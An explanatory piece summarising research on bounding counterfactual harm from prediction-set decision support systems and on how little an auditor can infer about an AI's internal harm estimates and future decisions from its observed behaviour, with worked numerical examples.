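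Many AI systems advise people instead of acting on their own. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and require the expert to choose from it. Earlier work had found that this can improve average accuracy, because the expert doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI. But the system causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with the shortlist. The default action here is to let the expert work alone.

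Straitouri and colleagues wanted to limit this harm before anyone uses the system, using only records of experts working alone. The stronger of the two assumptions they consider is that an expert who picks the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter list that includes it. Under this assumption, the system does harm only when the expert would have been right alone and the shortlist leaves out the right answer. One can count these cases by running the system on old records, but no experiment can verify the assumption.

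The weaker assumption is that experts are at least as accurate on average with a shorter list, as long as the list includes the right answer. Experiments can test this assumption, but it gives only a range for the harm.

Suppose experts working alone get 800 of 1,000 cases right. The shortlists leave out the right answer in 50 cases, including 20 that the experts got right. Under the stronger assumption, the system harms those 20 people, or 2%. In another 170 cases, the shortlist includes the right answer but the experts got it wrong alone. Under the weaker assumption, experts using the system should make at most 170 errors when the shortlist includes the right answer, but these could all be in cases they would have got right alone. Together with the first 20, that means the system could harm up to 190 people.

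The upper limit can be much too high. If every shortlist included all possible answers, the system would change nothing, but the limit would still be 20%, the experts' entire error rate. Testing the system could lower the limit. In the example, if experts using the shortlists got 900 cases right and 100 wrong, the shortlist would have left out the right answer in 50 of those 100. The system could then harm at most 70 people, 20 from those 50 cases and all of the other 50. But a test on real cases exposes people to the harm that the method is meant to prevent.

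Straitouri and colleagues choose the length of the shortlists using conformal risk control, which is related to the method that Jin and Egami use for treatment policies. Under the stronger assumption, a similar calculation applies to the harmful omissions in past cases. With 999 past cases and a limit of 2%, the shortlists may cause at most 19 harmful omissions in those cases.

Data from two studies of human predictions showed a trade-off between accuracy and harm. Shorter lists of possible answers exclude more wrong ones, which helps experts who would have chosen them, but they also exclude the right answer more often.

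### What behaviour reveals about an AI's own estimate of harm

An auditor might want to know whether an AI system expects its decisions to harm people. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer could infer about this from the system's decisions and their results. They assume the AI acts as if it maximises expected utility according to an internal structural causal model. They also assume the AI is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right outcome probabilities for every decision in the environment where people have observed it.

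A grounded AI's model is then one of the compatible models, so its estimate of harm must lie within the harm range. For treatment 2, that range is 0 to 20%. The theorem as printed gives different limits, which are correct for the probability that a person does well under both actions, but not for harm. For a default that succeeds 80% of the time, they would imply that the default harms at least 60% of people compared with itself.

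If two AIs both maximise survival, they will behave identically even if one believes treatment 2 harms nobody and the other believes it harms 20% of patients. The auditor could learn more from a harm-averse AI. If it follows the oracle rule with λ = 2 and refuses to give treatment 2, it must estimate that the treatment harms more than 15% of patients. But the auditor would have to know λ, because an AI with a higher λ might refuse the treatment even if it expected less harm.

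Bellot and colleagues also allow for an AI whose beliefs are only approximately right, which widens the range. If its estimates of the two survival rates could each be wrong by 5 percentage points, it might believe that treatment 2 harms up to 25% of patients. Their result for fairness is more discouraging. They prove that no behaviour can rule out the possibility that an AI believes a person would have fared equally well as a member of a different group.

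Predicting what the AI will do in new conditions can be just as hard. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses whether to give a treatment, and two internal models fit everything that observers have seen. The AI must then choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. According to the first model, 80% of them will do well with the treatment and 20% without it. According to the second, 40% will do well with it and 80% without it. The AI will treat these patients if it has the first model, but not if it has the second.

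Bellot and colleagues prove that if an AI knows that some part of its environment has changed but not how, its past behaviour can't rule out any decision. They conclude that safety depends partly on designing AI systems' world models or finding out what those models contain, because observing the systems' behaviour is not enough.
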